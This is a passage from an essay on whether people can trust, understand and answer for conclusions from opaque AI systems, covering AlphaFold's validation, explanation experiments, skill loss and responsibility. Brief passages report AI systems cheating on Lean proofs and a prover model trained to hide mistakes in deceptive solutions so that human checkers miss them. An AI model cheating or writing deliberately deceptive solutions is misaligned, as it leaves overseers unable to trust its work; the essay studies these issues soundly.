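To show that the fifth step is a practical problem, Koskinen describes an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues. They designed a small printed patch that looks to people like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the photograph "toaster", whatever else was in it. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake of the same kind.

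One could resist the argument by treating the scientist and the AI system as a single thinker. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that a tool can become part of a person's mind, and points out that much of what goes on in our own heads is hidden from us too. For example, we use our memories without monitoring how they work. Koskinen replies that hidden mental processes don't count as grounds for a claim in science. A chemist may get an idea in the bath, but she then has to justify it with evidence that other people can inspect. A claim that comes from an opaque system may have no such separate justification. Koskinen therefore doesn't object to scientists using AI to suggest hypotheses that they then test by other means.

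Her fifth step sets a very high standard because it requires somebody who knows everything that matters about the process. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that people can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. Another reply, whose main example is the protein predictor AlphaFold 2, is that people may not need to trust the system at all.

### How scientists check AlphaFold

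Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP collect protein structures that laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. They give the competing teams only the amino acid sequences and ask them to predict the shapes. They then lay each prediction over the measured structure to score it. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that fall within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is about the width of a small atom.) If those percentages are 60, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 87.

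The organisers regard a score of 90 as roughly equivalent to an experimental result. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. No earlier system had come close. Greener (2025), a structural bioinformatician, recalls writing a short program to sort the organisers' table of results and thinking it must be broken, because one group seemed to have beaten everyone else at everything.

AlphaFold also produces a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score, called pLDDT, estimates how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match a measured structure. Scientists generally treat scores above 90 as very reliable and scores below 70 as doubtful. They can therefore rely on one part of a predicted structure and ignore another.

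Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold as a counterexample to Koskinen. He argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need it to be reliable, which is an empirical matter, but don't need to trust it. Researchers must have tested it convincingly in the context where others want to use it, and those researchers must be trustworthy. On this view, scientists still depend on responsible people, who have evidence about the system's accuracy although they can't say why a particular protein has the shape it does.

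Hardwig would probably say that this is the wrong kind of evidence, because it supports trusting the source but doesn't bear on the protein. Critics have answered that a good reason to think a source is reliable is also evidence for what it reports. That seems right, at least for instruments. A nurse who knows that a thermometer is accurate can take its reading as evidence that her patient has a fever, even if she doesn't know how it works.

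Ortmann also has a good answer to Koskinen's second step, which is that scientists need to trust their colleagues because colleagues can cheat, and AlphaFold has no reason to. This answer fits some AI systems less well. In mathematics, for example, Kevin Buzzard's questions about Lean proofs are partly meant to catch AI systems that cheat. The answer also doesn't remove Koskinen's worry about values, since a network may in effect trade off kinds of error in ways that no person chose.

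Ortmann's condition that reliability holds for "a given context" has become more important as scientists have learned more about AlphaFold's limits. Berkeley Lab reports that a study in *Nature Methods* compared AlphaFold's predictions with high-quality experimental data. The team concluded that the predictions are best considered "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and that experiments are still essential for confirming the details. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025), by biochemists at Duke University, notes that predictions often contain long stretches with low confidence scores, especially for proteins from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Some of these stretches are nearly right, while others, which the researchers call "barbed wire", look nothing like real protein.

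The specialists best able to judge AlphaFold's predictions seem to treat them as something to check. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a critical blog by university teachers in North Carolina, only 6% of the structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein said that they usually or always trusted AlphaFold's results. Laboratories are also publishing more measured structures than before. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, a blog post that is more favourable to AlphaFold, says this is because predictions help scientists decide which experiments to do. Checking the predictions is compatible with admiring AlphaFold, which the computational biologist Outeiral still considered the most significant advance in his field this century in August 2026.

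### Does AlphaFold produce knowledge?

Scientists often use AlphaFold's predictions without checking them. By 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million protein structures, while laboratories had measured only about 170,000 by 2020. In drug research, for example, scientists may use another program to design molecules that fit a predicted structure, then test selected molecules in the laboratory but not the structure itself.

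A 2025 paper, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether these untested structures count as scientific knowledge. It sets out three claims that all look plausible but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human has it or has any way of getting at it.

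They conflict because nobody has a theory of protein folding from which AlphaFold's predictions follow. If the predictions do follow from a general principle, that principle is somewhere inside the network, where no one can read it.

The paper defends the claim about untested predictions by pointing out that astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061, because they can calculate it from a known theory. But someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that hers will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Similarly, if a "science guru" were very good at predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, few people would give him the prize for them. The paper therefore keeps the first two claims and gives up the third, so it accepts that science can know things no human knows. It draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that what science knows does not depend on what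 is in any individual scientist's mind.

This solution works only if the network contains a principle of folding and, as with Beisbart's weather networks, nobody can tell whether it does. If AlphaFold contains only correlations, its untested predictions are not knowledge by the paper's own standard.

It may be easier to give up the claim about untested predictions. The lottery is only a loose comparison, because a ticket-holder has the same evidence about every ticket, including the winner, while AlphaFold's predictions and confidence scores differ from one protein to the next. In any case, a researcher who starts designing a drug from a predicted structure doesn't have to decide whether she knows the structure is right. She can accept it as a premise, provided she has some idea of how likely it is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

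### What 300 correct answers show

Durán and Formanek argue that reliability is enough to justify belief in a computer's result, even if nobody can follow the steps. Their view, called *computational reliabilism*, adapts Alvin Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. They list four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable: checks that the program does what its designers intended and that its results fit the world; robustness analysis, which varies the assumptions to see if the result holds; the history of similar programs, including failures; and expert knowledge. Each source must itself be reliable, so people also have to be able to defend the tests.

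CASP tests AlphaFold on structures that were not available to it, which counters the objection in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that nobody can use standard tests of this kind on a previously unknown structure. The limit of such tests is how far a good result in one set of cases supports a conclusion about another, and this can partly be calculated.

If people check 300 of a system's conclusions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

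Even with errors limited to 1%, 200 million predictions could include two million wrong ones, and scientists could not tell from the record which they were. Confidence scores help because scientists can keep separate records for predictions with high and low scores.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent random samples from the cases where people will use the system. Suppose that the 300 checked proteins belong to only ten families, and that a system that gets one member of a family right gets them all right. Then 300 correct results provide only as much evidence as ten independent checks, and the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 26%. Choosing among systems causes a different problem. If a laboratory trains 100 models that each have an error rate of 1%, about five of them will pass all 300 checks by luck. Anyone who sees only those five will overestimate their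 accuracy.

Developers usually test a network on data from the same source as its training data. Networks that do equally well on such a test can behave very differently in actual use, and developers cannot look inside to find out which ones learned something that will carry over. Rare cases make this worse, because many fields have so many possible unusual events that some keep happening, even though each one is unlikely. For reasons like these, Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a track record alone cannot justify belief in a deep network's reliability.

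Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, but he thinks the justification must be of a new kind, because the usual reasons for relying on instruments and experts don't apply. People can rely on a mercury thermometer because mercury expands in a regular way as it warms, or on a conventional simulation because it follows a procedure that theory supports. They can rely on a human expert because they may presume that she follows the standards of her field. With a network, they have no known physical process or procedure to rely on, and the network has no professional standards to follow.

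A reason to think that unchecked cases are like the checked ones could also support a track record. Skolnick attributes AlphaFold's success to the essentially complete library of single protein domains. This gives such a reason, but only for single domains.

### Conclusions nobody can check

People can sometimes check a machine's conclusion that they couldn't have reached themselves and add it to the machine's track record, although this may be harder the more impressive the conclusion is. Nobody could have worked out most of AlphaFold's structures from the amino acids alone, but a laboratory can measure one with X-rays. Programmers can recompute a chess tablebase, and a proof checker can verify a theorem whose proof nobody has read.

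The serious difficulty is with conclusions that people can neither reach nor check, such as a forecast of how a new policy will affect a country in fifty years. A system's track record has to come from questions that people can check, which are probably easier. Suppose people can check nine-tenths of a system's answers, and it errs on 1% of those and on half of the rest. Its overall error rate is nearly 6%, but people will measure about 1%, however many answers they check.

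More testing does not necessarily fill the gap. In a 2026 paper on AlphaFold and laboratory research, the economists Mohnen and Gans warn that "more experimental data need not mean broader experimental data". Scientists can go on adding structures without learning about new kinds of protein. The better approach is to sort checkable questions by difficulty and see whether the system does worse on the harder ones. If it does, there is good reason to distrust its answers to the hardest questions. If it doesn't, that is some evidence in its favour, though the system could still fail suddenly, as the network that replaced part of a climate model did.

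Philosophers have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, hold that a version of this argument applies to systems such as AlphaFold, whose success suggests that they accurately represent important features of the world. If so, they should also be accurate on cases people haven't checked. But the climate network's success on its test data didn't carry over to a warmer sea. So the argument supports trusting an AI slightly beyond its record, on cases where the same features matter, but gives much less support for trusting it on a new kind of question.

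### How much to defer

Someone who relies on an AI system still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks this about "artificial epistemic authorities", his term for systems that are demonstrably better than their users in some field. Linda Zagzebski has argued that a human authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, not just be added to them. If the same holds for AI, the user should simply adopt the system's answer.

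There is a strong argument for deferring to an AI system even when one disagrees with it. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, its user answers them correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a hundred questions they will disagree about 23 times, and the system will be right in about 19 of those cases. If the user followed her own view whenever they disagreed, she would get about 80 questions right, compared with about 95 if she always deferred.

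Lange accepts that people should usually defer, but he doesn't think they should set aside their own reasons. A user may wrongly assume that the system has already taken those reasons into account. The system shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn her of a mistake. And if she gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained answer, she has no reasoning left. He therefore treats the system's answer as a weighty reason among others, and holds that a user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

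- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees;
- the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last of these explains when the arithmetic doesn't apply. A farmer may know that cold air collects in his valley and that the nearest weather station is on a hill. On most days he should believe the forecast over his own guess, but he has good reason to expect frost when none is forecast, because he and the system are using different information.

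Lange's rules are less helpful with superhuman conclusions. A user who couldn't have begun to answer the question has no independent reasons to weigh, so in practice she must accept or reject the answer as a whole. She may have no human authority to consult either. Another AI system may give the same answer, but if it learned from much the same data, it may have made the same mistake. That leaves her to ask whether the question belongs to the field in which the AI was validated, which its track record can't settle.

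### Asking the expert why

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that people get less from being able to question a human expert than they think. For most people an expert's reasoning is already "a genuine 'black box'", because they would need something like the expert's training to follow it, but they still act reasonably and ethically when they defer to the expert. Ross thinks people want AI to be transparent mainly as a sign that it deserves trust, so an opaque system may be acceptable if they can establish that it does in some other way. She thinks opacity can still do harm. A system that helps decide who gets a loan or parole may combine facts such as someone's address and university in a way that amounts to judging them by race, and this is harder to rule out when the system is more opaque.

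Hardwig is even more doubtful about a layperson's questions. They may expose an obvious quack, but if she raises an objection, only the expert or his colleagues can judge whether it is a good one. Her most useful questions are often about the expert himself, such as whether he has a financial interest in the answer or is covering for a colleague. She can ask similar questions about an AI system, including who built it and who paid for the tests.

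For the layperson, then, depending on an opaque AI is much like depending on a human expert. The difference is that other experts can check a human expert's reasoning. A patient may not be able to follow her doctor's reasoning, but other doctors can ask for it, find any mistakes and warn everyone else. The patient benefits from their questions without having to understand the answers. This is why Ross and Koskinen can both be right: Ross describes an individual who depends on an expert, and Koskinen describes a community in which no one is an expert on how the system reached its conclusion.

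A human expert's reasons may also be misleading, since people are often wrong about how they reached a judgement, but her colleagues can still assess whether those reasons support her conclusion. People can assess a chatbot's argument in the same way, as the newcomer did when she checked the derivation of the tides for herself. When a system gives only an answer, specialists have to rely on its track record. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, commenting on an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, says that answers to some problems are fragile when nobody can survey the steps behind them, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check them.

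Human experts have their clearest advantage over opaque AI when a forecast extends beyond any track record, because other experts can examine their reasoning. An engineer who forecasts that a canister of nuclear waste will stay sealed for 100,000 years has never seen such a forecast come true, and nobody alive will find out whether she is right. But other engineers can examine her figures for the thickness of the metal, the rate of corrosion and the movement of groundwater, and check many of them by experiment. They might decide that her corrosion figure is too optimistic and that 40,000 years would be safer. If an AI system made the same forecast and nobody could find out what it was based on, engineers would have nothing to correct and could judge the forecast only by the system's success with much shorter ones.

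## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on AI?

People who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right often ask the system to explain it. A useful explanation would make them more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers test this by giving people a task and an AI's suggested answer, with or without an explanation, and making sure some answers are wrong. They call accepting a wrong answer *overreliance* and rejecting a right one *underreliance*.

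Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, because people who saw them made better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the experiments they reviewed the AI was much better at the task than the people were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. An explanation that only persuaded them to copy the AI more often would therefore have seemed to help.

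Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, as identified by LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

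People judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, which beat both the AI and people working alone (82%). When they also saw an explanation, they judged 88% correctly, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers suspect that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to be wary of the AI.

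### Explanations that people can check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people often accept an AI's wrong answers because checking them is hard work. In the first of five experiments, 340 people judged which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in one maze out of five. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze.

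The drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but it made them accept fewer on mazes of 50 by 50. Solving a small maze takes only a little longer than tracing a route through it, but on a large maze tracing saves a lot of work. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned them more money. So overreliance isn't inevitable. But the AI's wrong routes always passed through a wall, so anyone who traced one would find the mistake, while a mistake in a chatbot's argument may be harder to spot.

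*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalized this into the theory that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets her check the answer. Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to the solution of a problem that is slow to solve but quick to check. Formal proofs have the same property. Highlighted words in a review show a reader which words influenced the AI, but she still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. The theory implies that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the system reached its answer, since any valid route to the exit shows that the answer is right. But a route that passes through a wall shows only that the explanation is bad, because another route may still lead to the same exit.

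Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 shows a clear benefit from explaining. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations. One of the five successes also appears to be a trivia experiment that Bansal and colleagues, a group that included both Fok and Weld, had listed among those where people with the AI's help did not outperform both people and the AI alone.

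### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots can explain almost any answer fluently, including wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, which confirms the earlier finding about agreement. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot gave its sources, which fits the idea that people need something to check. Sources are useful for this only if they are real and relevant.

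Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people without special expertise to judge factual claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, and let them inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They consistently inspected it, but less often when the system also gave them a written explanation, which for some of them took the place of checking. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed weak.

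People also make the opposite mistake and trust AI too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) surveys earlier work, including cases where users kept rejecting suggestions from systems much more accurate than they were, even when the suggestions came with explanations. A good explanation should raise people's trust when the answer is right and lower it when the answer is wrong, which is harder than just raising or lowering trust overall.

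In most of these experiments, people had some way of judging the answer for themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried to prevent this by giving high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were meant to be too hard for them. The problems came from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the long working text it produces before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups read explanations that a different model wrote after the answers were fixed. One group read an argument for each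 answer, and the other read arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help. Their figures support this only in part. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but by only four points for wrong ones. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones, so they did help. Overall, people who saw the traces judged 60% of the answers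 correctly, the same as those who read two-sided arguments.

The differences are also uncertain, because each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, a seven-point gap between two groups would arise by chance about one time in three. Arguments on both sides seem promising, although Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from a similar approach, which explained the AI's two most likely answers. The clearest result is that every group did badly. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the five groups scored between 54% and 60%.

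People's own knowledge helped more than most of the explanations. Among those who saw only the answer, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve it. Those who knew the method could compare the AI's answer with their own.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how each one works, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The drop was much smaller for facts or procedures, such as the capitals of countries or how to cook a dish. People seem to judge what they know fairly well, but are worse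 at judging whether they understand why.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could create several illusions of this kind in science. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because they have a tool that predicts it. They may also think they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool can test, or think the tool is neutral when it reflects the choices of the people who built it and supplied its data. If a whole field used the same tools, there might be nobody left whose approach was different enough to notice these mistakes. This argument is about what could happen, and it is more plausible for an individual scientist than for a whole field, where rivals have reasons to find each other's mistakes.

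Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, have a similar worry about ordinary users. A search engine gives people several documents to compare, while a chatbot gives them one fluent answer. They say this can produce "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment", but they report no experiment measuring how often it happens.

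In the exam experiment, Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments and the lowest to the actual reasoning traces. But the one-sided arguments couldn't describe how the AI reached its answer, because a different model had written them afterwards.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may be a useful warning. A clear trace made people feel they had followed the reasoning, but this did little to help them judge the answer.

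These ratings show that people can be wrong about how a system works, but they don't measure how well people understood the physics, because nobody asked them to explain it in their own words or to predict what would happen if the problem changed slightly.

### What people can do afterwards

One way to test understanding is to take the AI away. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the original report of the programming experiment that Heidari and Mohseni cite, describes such a test with software developers learning Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 developers were mostly junior and all new to Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole program if asked. All the developers then took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest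 on questions about finding errors in code.

These developers were in much the same position as someone with a machine-checked proof. They could see whether their program worked, but many could not say why it worked or why a similar program failed.

Quiz scores differed widely depending on how people used the assistant. Twelve people who let it write or repair most of their code averaged about 33%. Another twelve, who asked it to explain its code or asked only about the concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people without AI. As Anthropic acknowledges, this doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects understanding, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or more able ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task, so it is little evidence of what they would remember a month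 later.

An experiment with schoolchildren deals better with the problem of choice, because the researchers decided who got which kind of help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version designed to give hints without giving away the answer, and some had no chatbot. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had not had one. This harm largely disappeared for students who had used the hint-giving version, probably because of how it was designed.

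In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, and then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across many controlled studies, in which people do better work with AI but their ability afterwards is unchanged or weaker. But its purpose is to point out a gap in the evidence. Experiments can measure learning in small groups, and companies can measure AI use among millions of people, but neither shows whether AI is weakening skills on a large scale.

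### Learning from a system that is better than anyone

A good teacher could have taught the developers Trio without any AI. Learning something from a system is much harder when no teacher knows it yet.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Their paper, which first appeared in 2023, describes a search for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. It worked roughly as follows:

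1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions.
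3. They discarded concepts that fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's own, because people probably knew those already.
4. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. The players first looked for the best move unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions that used the same concepts.

All four players found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage of the study than in the first. They were working out new cases without the system's help, which looks like the fifth stage of the newcomer's progress with the tides. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system as well as defer to it.

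Philosophers would still disagree about what the grandmasters had gained. Each concept was an unnamed pattern of numbers, and a player might learn to recognise where it applies without being able to put it into words. Grimm could call that understanding, but Hills also requires an explanation. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than from practice with unusual positions. The second step removed any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength people could ever share. The method wouldn't help with the 549-move win either, because a tablebase has no internal patterns to search.

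A different approach is to train the system to give answers that people can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, after finding that training a model only to get the right answer made its written solutions harder for people to check. They set up a game between two models. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the *prover*, sometimes had to write correct solutions and sometimes wrong ones, and in both cases it was trained to get the verifier to accept them. Over many rounds, the verifier became better at rejecting wrong solutions, and the prover's correct solutions became clearer.

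This carried over to people. As training went on, human judges with limited time became better at recognising that the honest solutions were right, but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones, because the prover had learned to hide mistakes as well as avoid them. Training for checkable solutions also improved accuracy nearly half as much as training for correct answers alone. Someone who can confirm an answer in another way, such as by running a program, might prefer the more accurate model, while someone who has to judge the solution by reading it might prefer the more checkable one.

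### When nobody can check the answer

Kirchner's experiment, like those on mazes, reviews, fact-checking and exam questions, measured correct reliance, meaning whether people accepted the right answers. A person can do that without understanding why an answer is right. The experiments with developers, schoolchildren, logic puzzles and grandmasters come closer to measuring understanding, because they tested what people could do without the AI. Even in those experiments, a good score may reflect a skill more than a grasp of why it works.

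All of these experiments needed known answers or a trusted way to get them, such as AlphaZero in the experiment with grandmasters. So an experiment of this kind can't directly test how well people judge a conclusion that nobody can check. The exam experiment comes closest because most participants had no way to find the answers, although the researchers knew them.

Suppose those participants judged a system that is right 90% of the time, and accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With a one-sided argument to read, they would accept 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. About 92% of the answers they accepted would be right, only slightly more than the 90% they would get by accepting everything, and they would reject about a quarter of the right answers.

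If Fok and Weld are right, presenting explanations differently won't change this unless it gives people something they can check. When people can't judge a conclusion as a whole, the explanation has to break it into parts that somebody can test separately, as other engineers could test the figures behind the forecast for the nuclear waste canister. If the conclusion has no such parts, how convincing the explanation feels is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true, and people would do better to rely on the system's record on the most similar questions they can check.

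## Can people answer for a decision whose grounds they do not understand?

People who rely on a system's track record may have to defend a decision to someone the decision has harmed. They can truthfully say that the system is usually right. Whether that is enough depends on what it means to answer for a decision.

### Answering for a decision and deserving blame

David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that people have three conceptions of responsibility. An action is *attributable* to a person if it expresses what she cares about or is committed to. In later work, Shoemaker says she is *answerable* for it if she can cite her reasons, which makes regret or pride a fitting response to how well she judged. She is *accountable* for it if other people can fittingly be angry with her, or grateful to her, because of the regard she showed them.

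Suppose the captain of a chess team leaves out a player who would have won. The player can ask for her reasons, and she may regret a poor judgement. But he has grounds for resentment only if she left him out from spite, say, or didn't bother to look at his results.

Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division and defends a single account, on which being responsible for something means being open to a demand to justify it. Even so, when someone has relied on an opaque system, it is useful to separate the question of whether she owes people her reasons from the question of whether anyone could fairly be angry with her, because she may owe reasons even if anger would be unfair.

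### Knowing what one is doing

Philosophers have traditionally held, following Aristotle, that a person is responsible for what she does only if she has enough control over it and knows what she is doing. The second requirement is called the *epistemic condition*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that this kind of responsibility makes someone eligible for praise or blame, so the condition mainly limits accountability.

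Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light, and a wiring fault that nobody could have foreseen electrocutes her neighbour. "Flipping the switch", "turning on the light" and "electrocuting the neighbour" all describe the same action, but she could have known it only under the first two descriptions. She is therefore responsible for flipping the switch but not for electrocuting anyone. More generally, a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it under the descriptions that matter morally.

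Aristotle listed several things a person may be ignorant of, including what she is doing, whom she is doing it to and what instrument she is using. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) points out that philosophers often forget the instrument. He thinks a judge who bases a decision on an AI system's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the system arrived at it, in a sense doesn't know what she is doing.

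Some philosophers doubt that the epistemic condition is needed at all, or that it adds anything to the condition about control. On the second view, a woman who doesn't know about the faulty wiring has no control over whether she electrocutes her neighbour. *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Montminy 2021) answers these doubts and keeps the condition. The woman's ignorance excuses her whether or not the condition is separate from control.

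Ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for it, such as an electrician who ignored a warning about the wiring. But if he didn't realise that ignoring the warning was wrong, it seems we need to find some earlier fault, and then perhaps another before that. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have used arguments of this kind to suggest that people are seldom to blame for what they do in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports that philosophers used to regard the condition as fairly straightforward, and that it became clear only in the last twenty years or so that it raises sceptical problems of its own.

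### Herbert and April

Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith apply the epistemic condition to AI. They imagine a manager, Herbert, who decides which applicants get an important job. He uses a system that recommends whom to reject, and he has good reason to trust it because it is accredited. He rejects April, a Black woman, on the system's recommendation, but the system is biased against Black women.

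Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is also not to blame for his ignorance, because he had good grounds for trusting the system. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not morally responsible for the discrimination.

They find this troubling because people who may face blame have an incentive to take care, and because April may want somebody to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends. They compare her with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but many people took part in building and using the system that harmed April.

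It is often hard to blame those people instead. When many people contribute to a harm, it may be unclear who is responsible, or nobody may be responsible enough to blame. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The developers may not have been able to foresee that an unusual combination of facts would produce a biased result. They cannot easily test for bias against gay applicants, for example, because their data often don't record sexual orientation. They may even have built the least biased system possible, and so have done nothing wrong, although it still treats a few people unfairly.

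Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision and to have an explanation of the system's recommendation. Suppose the explanation shows that the system gave most weight to April's university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert may notice that the university is a historically Black college and that the postcode belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood. He can then check how the system ranks people with otherwise similar applications. He may not be certain that the system discriminates, but he can now know that it very well might. If he follows its recommendation without checking, April can fairly blame him.

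### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications. He puts April in his top three because of her experience, excellent grades at Yale, foreign language and work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found a pattern he missed. For example, people with this combination of qualifications may soon leave for better jobs.

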